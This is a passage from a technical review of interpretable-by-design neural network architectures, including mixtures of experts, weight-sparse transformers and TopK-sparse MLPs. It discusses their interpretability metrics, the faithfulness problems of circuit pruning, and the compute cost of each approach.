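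But Cunningham and colleagues edited a model with an SAE without running the reconstruction, which avoids this kind of damage. So the result shows that Monet is better than a model that runs on SAE reconstructions, but it is little evidence of whether Monet's experts are easier to understand than SAE units.

Monet does not answer the 2023 objection as it applies to monosemanticity. Its large number of experts should help with the shortage of units that the one-neuron counterexample relies on, but the experts share halves, so it is hard to say how many there really are. Park and colleagues also did not test whether experts mix unrelated features across their whole range of scores.

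### Wider layers and a game of chess

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues addressed neurons more directly in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), which introduces a design called MoE-X. They first asked which properties of an ordinary MLP layer make its neurons easier to interpret, using chess because the true state of the board is always known.

The experiments used eight-layer models trained to predict the next character in written records of games. Coverage measures how well individual neurons in the sixth layer indicate facts about the board. It is the average, over many such facts, of the highest F1 score that any neuron in the layer achieves for each fact. A neuron's F1 score is high only if it fires on most positions where the fact holds and on few where it doesn't.

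Widening the MLP layer increased coverage more efficiently than widening the whole model. A layer with 8,192 neurons reached 0.53, while a model with 2,048 neurons per layer plus an SAE with 4,096 units reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. Making activations sparser with ReLU or a TopK rule usually helped too, but the sparsest layers weren't always the best. This fits Bricken and colleagues' experience with one-hot models.

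The wide layer's advantage over the SAE comes partly from having twice as many units, since coverage takes the best unit for each fact. The SAE was also trained on the residual stream rather than the MLP neurons. Still, the comparison with narrower layers is good evidence that width matters, because the wide and narrow layers both use plain neurons from the same kind of model.

Very wide layers take a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues turned to mixtures of experts. A mixture of experts is exactly equivalent to one wide MLP layer that places all the experts' neurons side by side and multiplies each expert's neurons by its routing score. Most neurons in this layer are zero. Two problems remain. The neurons inside an active expert can all fire at once, and an ordinary router selects experts only for performance.

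MoE-X uses ReLU inside the experts and sends each token to those likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting active neurons would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number instead. It treats an expert's input weights as draws from a normal distribution, which gives a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ for the values its neurons receive before the ReLU. With $D$ neurons and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the expected number of active neurons is

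$$D\,\Phi(\mu/s)$$

For an expert with 1,000 neurons, this gives an estimate of 500 active neurons if the mean is zero and about 160 if the mean is one standard deviation below zero, so the router ranks the second case higher. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through this estimate, which pushes the selected experts towards greater sparsity. An expert with no active neurons would rank highest but contribute nothing, so the language-modelling loss has to counteract this pressure.

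Yang and colleagues report that, on ordinary text, MoE-X achieved lower perplexity than GPT-2 and was more interpretable than SAE-based approaches. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it is a weak performance baseline.

MoE-X is stronger evidence than Monet against the 2023 rejection of architectural changes. Its chess results suggest that reducing a layer's shortage of neurons makes them easier to interpret, even under cross-entropy loss. The results are still consistent with Bricken and colleagues' narrower claim that such changes won't make a model fully monosemantic. Coverage is 0.53, so even the neuron that best tracks a typical fact about the board does so unreliably.

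### Work by other researchers

All the measurements of Monet and MoE-X above come from the teams that designed them, and those of the eigenvector method come from Pearce and colleagues. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) cites both mixture designs but studies standard mixtures of experts, and reports that their neurons are less polysemantic than those in dense models.

*Interpretable by Construction*, a status report by a developer building on PEER and Monet, is a closer outside test. Groups of experts in the developer's models specialised in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations without being assigned them. The developer hasn't yet shown that single experts are monosemantic, or that the inputs that activate an expert explain what it computes. The models had under a billion parameters and trained for less than a day on one or two graphics cards,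 so this isn't a replication of Monet's main results.

A reader commenting on the report raised an objection that applies to all these designs. If two experts can be active together, the first alone could mean "dog", the second alone "cat", and both at once "bird". Training on cross-entropy rewards a model for encoding such extra meanings, so superposition could move from single units into combinations of them. The reader suggested training against a fixed target instead, such as the outputs of a larger model, which is close to how a transcoder is trained.

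The developer's models allow up to 12 active experts per layer for each token, so many such combinations are possible. The developer proposed checking whether pairs of experts fire together more often than expected by chance. But experts for "Bayesian" and "statistics" should often fire together even if each has only one meaning, because the two topics often appear together. Reading the texts that activate both experts would be more informative, because it would show whether those texts combine the two topics or belong to a third.

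## Weight-sparse transformers and the dispute over their circuits

Monet and MoE-X limit how many units are active on a token, but later layers can still read any combination of the active ones. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

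The work on weight-sparse transformers is probably the best-known return to interpretability by design. Its lead author, Leo Gao, had also led OpenAI's 2024 work on scaling sparse autoencoders, a post hoc method. Gao and colleagues objected that circuits made of autoencoder units look simple only because each unit hides a complicated computation that nobody fully understands. Such a circuit may therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of units. According to a listener's notes on one of Gao's talks, another problem is that the errors of transcoders compound when researchers chain them across layers.

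### Why few connections should help

Suppose five neurons depend on whether the current text is inside quotation marks. If one residual channel (a single coordinate of the residual stream) carries this information, the neurons need five weights to read it. If the information is spread over ten channels, they need fifty. An ordinary model has all of those weights anyway, but a model with a fixed budget of nonzero weights has to take the other 45 from other computations. Training therefore favors giving a concept its own channel and using no more neurons for it than necessary.

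The design also eases the shortage of neurons that Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron counterexample depends on. Doubling both dimensions of a weight matrix quadruples its entries, but the number of nonzero weights can stay the same. The model then has twice as many neurons, each with half as many connections on average.

Weight sparsity does not force a neuron to have one meaning. A neuron with only four inputs can still respond to two unrelated things, and doing so may still reduce cross-entropy loss. The limit on nonzero weights only makes it harder to mix features and then separate them again.

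### Keeping weights at zero

At each training step, the optimizer updates all the weights as usual. The training code then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix.

For example, a matrix with four entries, of which two may be nonzero, might currently hold (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0). An update, with an exaggerated step size, changes the entries to (0.9, −0.3, 0.4, 0.1). The code keeps 0.9 and 0.4, so the third connection replaces the second. Because the optimizer computes gradients for the zero weights too, better connections can still be found throughout training.

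The model starts dense, and the permitted share of nonzero weights usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero when training ends. The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. Gao and colleagues made an exception for one dense table, which adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. The table is easy to interpret, and without it the model would need to use scarce weights to store which tokens often follow each other.

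They also made the activations somewhat sparse, keeping only the largest quarter at each point where one part of the model reads from or writes to another. Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. The training data was Python code generated by versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

### Pruning down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, the right token depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

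For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They defined circuits in finer detail than earlier work, which often treated an entire attention head as one node. A node here is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

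The pruning algorithm gives every node an adjustable number that determines whether the node stays in the circuit. It freezes the activation of each removed node at its average over the training data, which is known as mean ablation. The algorithm adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes in the circuit. Keeping or removing a node is an on-off choice with no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The same nodes stay in the circuit for every prompt and token.

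The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the correct token. Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of edges left in the circuit, averaged across tasks with a geometric mean.

### How a model closes a string

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it uses attention. In each attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, gives more weight to tokens whose keys match, and adds up the values according to those weights.

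In the training data, an opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, either `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embeddings of the two tokens write to different residual channels, one for double quotes and one for single quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it classifies them.
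3. A head in a later attention layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The final token's query is a positive constant, so this token attends mostly to the opening quote.
4. The head copies the classifier's value to the final token. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a closing single quote.

With made-up numbers, suppose there are ten tokens, the opening quote has a key of 5, the other nine have keys of 0, and the final token's query is 1. The opening quote then gets $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or 94%, of the attention. If its value is +1 or −1 and the other values are zero, the final token receives +0.94 or −0.94.

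The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges in total, of which the circuit uses nine. The rest connect them to other parts of the model, so they may also do things other than help close strings. Gao and colleagues looked at activations across the whole training distribution and found that one node in the circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They hand-picked this example and said that only some of the nodes were this clean.

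The researchers examined two other circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They had chosen all three tasks because their circuits looked simple. One of the two other circuits tracks the type of a variable in two attention steps, and they could explain it only partly.

The other circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model should close a nested list with only one bracket if the list is long enough. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two. Both predictions held for the full model, not just the pruned circuit, and the errors on long lists tracked the activation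 of the channel that stores the average.

The researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs they hadn't used to find it, which is better evidence than a tidy diagram. But the attack using long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability, which may use the same mechanism or may struggle with long lists for another reason.

### Sixteen times smaller

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that had the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged performance on that task.

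They also compared sparse models of different sizes. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but worsened the pretraining loss. Widening the model improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, and widening it with the same number of nonzero weights made the model more capable and its circuits smaller. However, the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training on more data generally gave a better model with larger circuits.

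Circuit size is an incomplete measure of how easy a model is to understand. Gao and colleagues also tested how well the circuits worked when each node could take only two values, since an on-off node is easier to describe than one whose strength matters. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights tended to do better on this test, even though their circuits were larger.

The 16-fold figure compares the neurons and channels of a sparse model with those of a dense one, and dense neurons are what researchers had turned to SAEs to avoid. A comparison with circuits made of SAE units or transcoders would bear more directly on the choice between design and post hoc analysis. (Dense neurons may be a less feeble baseline than they sound, since Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that they are as sparse a basis as SAEs.)

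### A model nobody would deploy

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics cards are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues thought better software could help, but that even specialised hardware couldn't close the gap.

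Weight-sparse transformers fail the requirement of competitive performance that Elhage and colleagues set in 2022. Gao and colleagues accept this, writing that it will be infeasible to train interpretable frontier models with their method. A forum post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives the main goal as a fully interpretable model of about GPT-3's ability, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such models work. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the paper's authors later called interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach" that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

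OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, unlike SoLU models, are built for research and not for use in products, so the original case for changing the architecture doesn't apply to them. Studying them helps researchers understand frontier models only if those models contain similar circuits. Gao and colleagues have some preliminary evidence of similarity, because sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, but models with different circuits could make the same mistakes.

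Some compromises may require less compute. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making only the attention sparse, after ordinary training, and reports circuits with up to 100 times fewer edges.

### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back.

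Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards predictions close to the dense model's in hybrid runs, where one model computes the early layers, a bridge translates the activations, and the other model computes the rest. Without the hybrid runs, the sparse model could have similar activations but use them differently.

A researcher can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change its activation and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with two four-layer sparse models, each bridged to the same four-layer dense model. In the first experiment, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and changed the sparse model's node for quote type as if the quote had been single. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they edited a node that indicates whether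 the current line should end in a colon, as a line starting with "while" does. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

These experiments show that the bridges can carry at least two hand-picked features from one model to the other. They don't show that the dense model computes those features the same way the sparse model does, because changing an activation tests how later layers use it, not how the model produced it.

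Each bridge is mathematically much like an SAE whose units are the sparse model's residual channels, so this method combines interpretable design with post hoc analysis. It still requires training a sparse model, and Gao and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to train one that covers everything a frontier model does. They suggest training one on a narrow range of text instead, such as cases of deception or refusal. OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), also calls the work a complement to the analysis of dense networks.

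### Are the circuits really there?

Pruning is a search for a small set of nodes that does well on a task. The search could succeed by finding a set that works on its own, even if the full model does the task differently. Earlier researchers had gotten good performance on vision tasks from networks with random weights just by masking parts of them.

Gao and colleagues had considered this problem. They said their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from random inputs rather than their average. But they thought mean ablation was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because pushing a network into an unfamiliar state should hurt its performance much more often than help it.

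Jacob Drori tested the method in an Anthropic Fellows Program project, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). He trained three sparse models and one dense model on simple children's stories. Each model had two layers and at most 1.4 million nonzero weights. He used three tasks: predicting "he" or "she" after a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop.

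The main result mostly replicated. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The sparse circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they could misrepresent the model.

He changed the pronoun task into a nonsense one, in which the "correct" next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these words a probability of over 95%. The ordinary task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss. It's somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but there is no reason for a model trained on stories to contain it at all.

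In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token back to the name, which was an important step. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended to every token equally. The circuit still reached the right answer because the head's value nodes were strongly active only on names.

Drori gives examples of nodes whose roles differ between the full model and the pruned circuit. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model didn't predict which of the two the sentence was. Another node, on the final token, tracked the gender of the first name only after pruning. The third example seems weaker. That node was positive on male names in the full model and became negative on female names in the circuit. Its activation is higher for male names in both cases, so later nodes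 could use it in much the same way, even though its meaning looks reversed.

A pruned circuit can behave differently from the full model on new inputs. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned on sentences where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. He ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. He then tried sentences where both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of these right, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits used only the second name and got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

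The last result may be due to the pruning data, which didn't distinguish the two rules. That would be easy to fix here, but only because Drori knew the alternative rule. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour often wouldn't know which rules the data needs to distinguish.

### How pruning can mislead

LayerNorm's rescaling explains part of the problem, because a transformer applies it to the residual stream just before making its prediction. Suppose the full model's vector is $(10, 30)$, where the first coordinate favours the correct answer, and the pruned model's is $(2, 1)$. Pruning has removed most of the support for the correct answer, but after both vectors are rescaled to length 1, the first coordinate is 0.32 in the full model and 0.89 in the pruned one.

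When Drori forced the pruned model to use the full model's scaling factors, the circuits became much larger for the same loss but not reliably more faithful. On the test with same-gender names, the change made circuits more faithful in the wider of two sparse models and less faithful in the narrower one.

A commenter on Drori's post described a more general cause, after seeing similar problems in work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit add 3 and −3 to the score of the correct token. Removing both changes nothing, so pruning can discard both, although removing either one alone would matter. With thousands of nodes, an algorithm can find many such cancellations. This undercuts Gao and colleagues' defence of mean ablation, because disrupting a network at random usually hurts performance, whereas pruning selects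 the disruptions that help.

The commenter proposes a test in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to remove, to make the loss as high as possible. In the example, it would remove only the node that adds 3. A circuit that survives this test is much more likely to be complete. The adversary needs some restrictions, such as making one choice for a whole batch of text, because it could otherwise exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit.

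Drori's results don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. He set removed activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their average (mean ablation). He later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would take about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. Another commenter was surprised, having generally found that mean ablation gives smaller circuits. Drori's models were also much smaller than OpenAI's, and his tasks involved English rather than code.

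Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that his results show little about weight-sparse training itself. That seems right, but the 16-fold comparison depends on pruning. Gao and colleagues pruned the sparse and dense models the same way, so the ratio is still informative, though it might rise or fall a great deal if both sets of circuits had to be faithful. The flaw is less of a problem for the bracket-counting circuit, because predictions based on that circuit held in the full model.

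Post hoc methods have a similar weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders that can write to several later layers. In a toy model whose workings were known, the transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed a single weight from an MLP layer, left the rest of the model intact, and recorded where the model's predictions changed across a sample of ordinary training text. This method avoids pruning, so it doesn't require choosing a task or removing a large set of nodes whose effects could cancel out.

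The researchers gave a language model the places where the weight mattered most, and it wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what those places had in common. To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function returned "true", then only where it returned "false", and compared the two results.

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only on tokens where the function returns "true" cuts the increase to 0.0001, recovering 90% of the effect. Restoring it only on the "false" tokens cuts the increase to 0.0008, recovering 20%. The score is 0.8, the lower of 0.9 and $1 - 0.2$. A weight counted as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and returned "true" on no more than half of all tokens.

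They tested one of OpenAI's code models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project, and Pythia-70M. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text the function came from | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
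| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most trustworthy, because it counts a weight only if its average score on new text is high and clearly above what noise could produce. Its figures are well below the 12 to 31% given for sparse models in the paper's abstract, and the 17 to 35% in an earlier conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*. The 12 to 31% range doesn't match any column.

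Sparse models did better on every version of the test and with all four language models used to write the functions, although the choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points. Some of the successes are very clear. For example, one weight in OpenAI's model matters only on the words "import" and "from", and the function that encodes this rule recovers essentially all of the weight's effect.

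Part of the gap comes from testing individual weights. A dense model spreads its computation over so many weights that removing one barely changes the loss, which leaves researchers little to explain. It could have a clear structure in some other set of units and still fail this test. But sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, so effect size doesn't explain the whole gap.

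The study supports weight-sparse training, and Drori's criticism doesn't apply to that support. But the study doesn't show that the pruned circuits are correct, because knowing when each weight matters is different from knowing which weights work together. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model fires on numbers. Most of its nine input weights have separate descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers, but someone would still have to work out how the model uses their combined contribution.

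Most weights also remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations, but this counts the zeros, which make up about 99% of the OpenAI model they tested. Of the weights that have an effect, 85% failed the strictest test. Some of those may have a clear role that the functions couldn't express, because the functions used only nearby tokens and couldn't check, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person.

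## Can training give each neuron one meaning, and at what cost?

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) showed that changing only how training starts can give most neurons in small artificial networks a single meaning without raising the loss. Eleven months later, Bricken and colleagues (2023), with Jermyn as a core contributor, rejected architectural changes. The team came to think that the equal losses were specific to the toy task.

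### Neurons that start out silent

The networks had to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. Each feature had its own random direction, and a typical input contained about eight features. The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024, and the loss was the squared error on the recovered features.

Jermyn and colleagues knew the true features, so they could measure how many each neuron responded to. They presented one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses. A neuron that gave 0.6 for one feature, 0.2 for another and nothing for the rest would score 0.75. They generally called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

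Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons fired for a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases.

As in the pentagon example, a negative bias acts as a threshold that filters out interference from other features. With eight features present, this interference is typically around 0.2 (a rough calculation that isn't in the paper and assumes directions of length 1). In one of the trained networks, monosemantic neurons did not activate until their feature reached a strength of about 0.4, a threshold that would exclude most of this interference.

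The researchers then tried setting the threshold in advance. They started the biases at around −1, low enough that no neuron fired, and let them decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well.

The effect of negative initial biases on the loss also depended on the network's width. With 16 to 128 neurons, there was no visible effect. With 256 to 512, the loss was slightly worse, and with more than 512, when there was at least one neuron for every feature, it was slightly better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that networks use polysemantic neurons to compensate for having too few neurons.

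Even the cleanest networks kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together these neurons computed a nearly linear function that slightly raised the output for every feature, to allow for the chance that a weak signal was real. The researchers could not have found this function by labeling each neuron separately, but it was easy to describe once they treated the neurons as a group. A few polysemantic neurons therefore needn't prevent people from understanding a layer.

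The toy result is limited evidence about language models. Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron counterexample concerns cross-entropy, but they note that squared error can be the same for clean and mixed neurons, so equal losses in the toy models are less surprising. The method was also fragile. On a harder task, computing absolute values, a negative starting bias was no longer enough, and the biases had to decay more slowly or the learning rate had to be higher. Once a typical input contained twice as many features as there were input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

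Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reduce the compute that wide layers need. They removed connections at random before training and kept the set of remaining connections fixed, but these networks did worse than dense ones given the same compute. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers later learned which connections to keep, but this took far more compute.

### Eight neurons out of 8,192

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues tests activation sparsity on actual text and with an ordinary language-modelling objective. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and each MLP layer computes

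$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations for each token and sets the others to exactly zero, so no later step can enlarge them again. In SoLU models, LayerNorm could enlarge activations that SoLU had shrunk.

The team trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They varied the width multiplier $M$, which is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, from 1 to 64. For each width they allowed 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons, or left TopK out to get a dense model. As in SAE training, they regularly reset neurons that had almost stopped firing. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

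Most of the analysis concerns the model with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, in which at most 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active on any token. It was the sparsest of the models with few dead neurons: 3.5% of its neurons were dead, compared with 22.9% at twice the width.

To score interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the texts that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used each description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

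| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Using the sparse model's descriptions, GPT-4o-mini put about 13% of texts in the wrong group, compared with 40% using descriptions from the dense model with the same loss. The dense models were trained on the same simple stories, so simple text alone can't explain the sparse model's high score. Most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width, since making the dense model eight times wider raised its score by only 0.06.

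This is the strongest evidence so far against a broad reading of the 2023 argument. The sparse model predicts text as well as a dense one, and its training used the kind of loss that was supposed to favour mixed neurons. But the result doesn't refute the narrower claim that architecture can't make a model fully monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues' argument depends on a shortage of neurons, and 8,192 per layer may be close to enough for children's stories. The researchers report that the neurons specialise in surface patterns, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions. Ordinary text contains far more features, many of them very rare.

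A score of 0.866 also doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. The remaining errors could come from poor descriptions, mistakes by GPT-4o-mini or neurons with more than one meaning, and the score doesn't show which. The test covers neurons one at a time, so it would miss any meaning that the model encodes in a pair of neurons.

### Do weak activations hide other meanings?

The SoLU evaluation was misleading because people saw only the texts on which a neuron fired most strongly. The Sparse Transformer's score partly shares this weakness, because the descriptions come from the strongest examples and the ten active test texts are sampled in a way that favors stronger activations.

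Suppose a neuron fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens about learning a lesson and with strength 0.1 on 400 unrelated tokens. Sampling in proportion to strength draws about seven of the ten active texts from the first group, even though that group accounts for a fifth of the neuron's activations. If the language model gets those seven right, the other three wrong and all ten silent texts right, the score is 0.85. If every activation were equally likely to be drawn, about two of the ten active texts would come from the first group, and the score would be about 0.60. A neuron can therefore score close to the reported average even if it usually fires for unrelated reasons.

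Weighting activations by strength is defensible because a strong activation changes the layer's output more. In the example, the 400 weak activations add up to less than half as much as the 100 strong ones. The problem is therefore less serious than it was for SoLU, where LayerNorm could undo this difference. But a complete list of what a neuron responds to would also have to cover the weak activations.

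Korznikov and colleagues published examples of weaker activations for 20 randomly chosen neurons, and these are partly reassuring. One neuron fires on the word "lesson" in phrases like "learned a hard lesson". At a tenth of its maximum strength, it still fires on "learned her lesson", or on "that" in "learned that". Another neuron is less consistent. At full strength, it fires on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in a story where a girl and her mother see "something beautiful" and the text then says what it was. At half strength, it often fires on the article that comes next, but also on "day" in "Earlier that day". At a tenth, it fires on words such as "it" and "in", in sentences that sometimes contain no surprise. The second neuron is active on 0.45% of tokens, about 15 times as many as the first.

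Scoring the same neurons on samples drawn equally from every level of activation would show how common the second pattern is. Korznikov and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could do this with few resources. Scoring the models with 16, 32 and 64 active neurons would also help, because the published scores compare one sparse model with three dense ones and don't show how much sparsity is necessary.

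### The price in width

Sparser models predict text less well, and wider models predict it better. Korznikov and colleagues found that a simple formula describes both effects across their 35 models:

$$L(M,K) = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on held-out stories. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015}$, an increase of about 3%. To cancel this, the width has to grow by a factor $r$ for which $r^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}$, so

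$$r = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

An eightfold cut in active neurons thus requires only 2.3 times as many neurons in total. This factor ranges from 1.9 to 3.0 across the confidence intervals for the two exponents. The formula is also only approximate. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss was 1.466. By the same formula, that gap is equivalent to changing the width by a factor of about 1.6.

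The 2.3 figure may understate how many more neurons are needed to replace a dense model with a sparse one, because it starts from a layer that is already sparse. The main sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss, which has $M = 4$.

This fits the suggestion in *Toy Models of Superposition* that avoiding superposition might take several times the width. We don't know whether the factor stays near eight for larger models. All the models here have the same depth and residual stream, and richer text could well require a larger factor.

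### Circuits of a dozen neurons

If neurons have clear meanings, the circuits they form should be easier to follow. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this prediction and searched for a small set that could produce it with all other neurons set to zero. With 11 neurons, the model kept over 95% of the original probability.

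Some neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Other neurons represent a character's hunger or the presence of a named character, and later neurons promote verbs and finally "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron as its label suggests.

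They repeated the search with 15 more prompts, for a total of 16. For 15 of the 16, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95% of the original probability. The median size was 12, and sizes ranged from 3 for "mirror" to 49 for "door".

A small circuit may not be the whole explanation. Removing the 11 neurons for "eat" reduced that word's probability to a fifth of its original value, but removing the three for "mirror" left 90% of the probability. The model evidently has other ways to produce the same word. The search also has the weakness that Drori found in pruning, since it looks for neurons that work when everything else is switched off. Because the circuits consist only of MLP neurons, they also don't explain how attention moves information about hunger from one word to another.

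In ordinary language models, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 MLP neurons to control subject-verb agreement. The contrast with 12 is suggestive, but the models and tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. Korznikov and colleagues also report no matching circuits from their dense models.

### Using known neurons to test other methods

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wanted a test model without superposition, and the Sparse Transformer comes close to being one. In its third layer, every MLP output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a known set of 8,192, one per neuron. SAEs assume that activations have this form, which is exactly true of these outputs.

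Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the layer's output and a transcoder on the same layer, and gave both the correct number of units and the correct number of active ones. They measured how well each recovered the neurons' output vectors, using the same average of best-match cosines that Conjecture used in its tests on artificial data. The SAE scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709.

An average cosine of 0.465 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees. The best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of around 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance, but much worse than one might expect under such favourable conditions. The transcoder's cosine of 0.709 was higher, but still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

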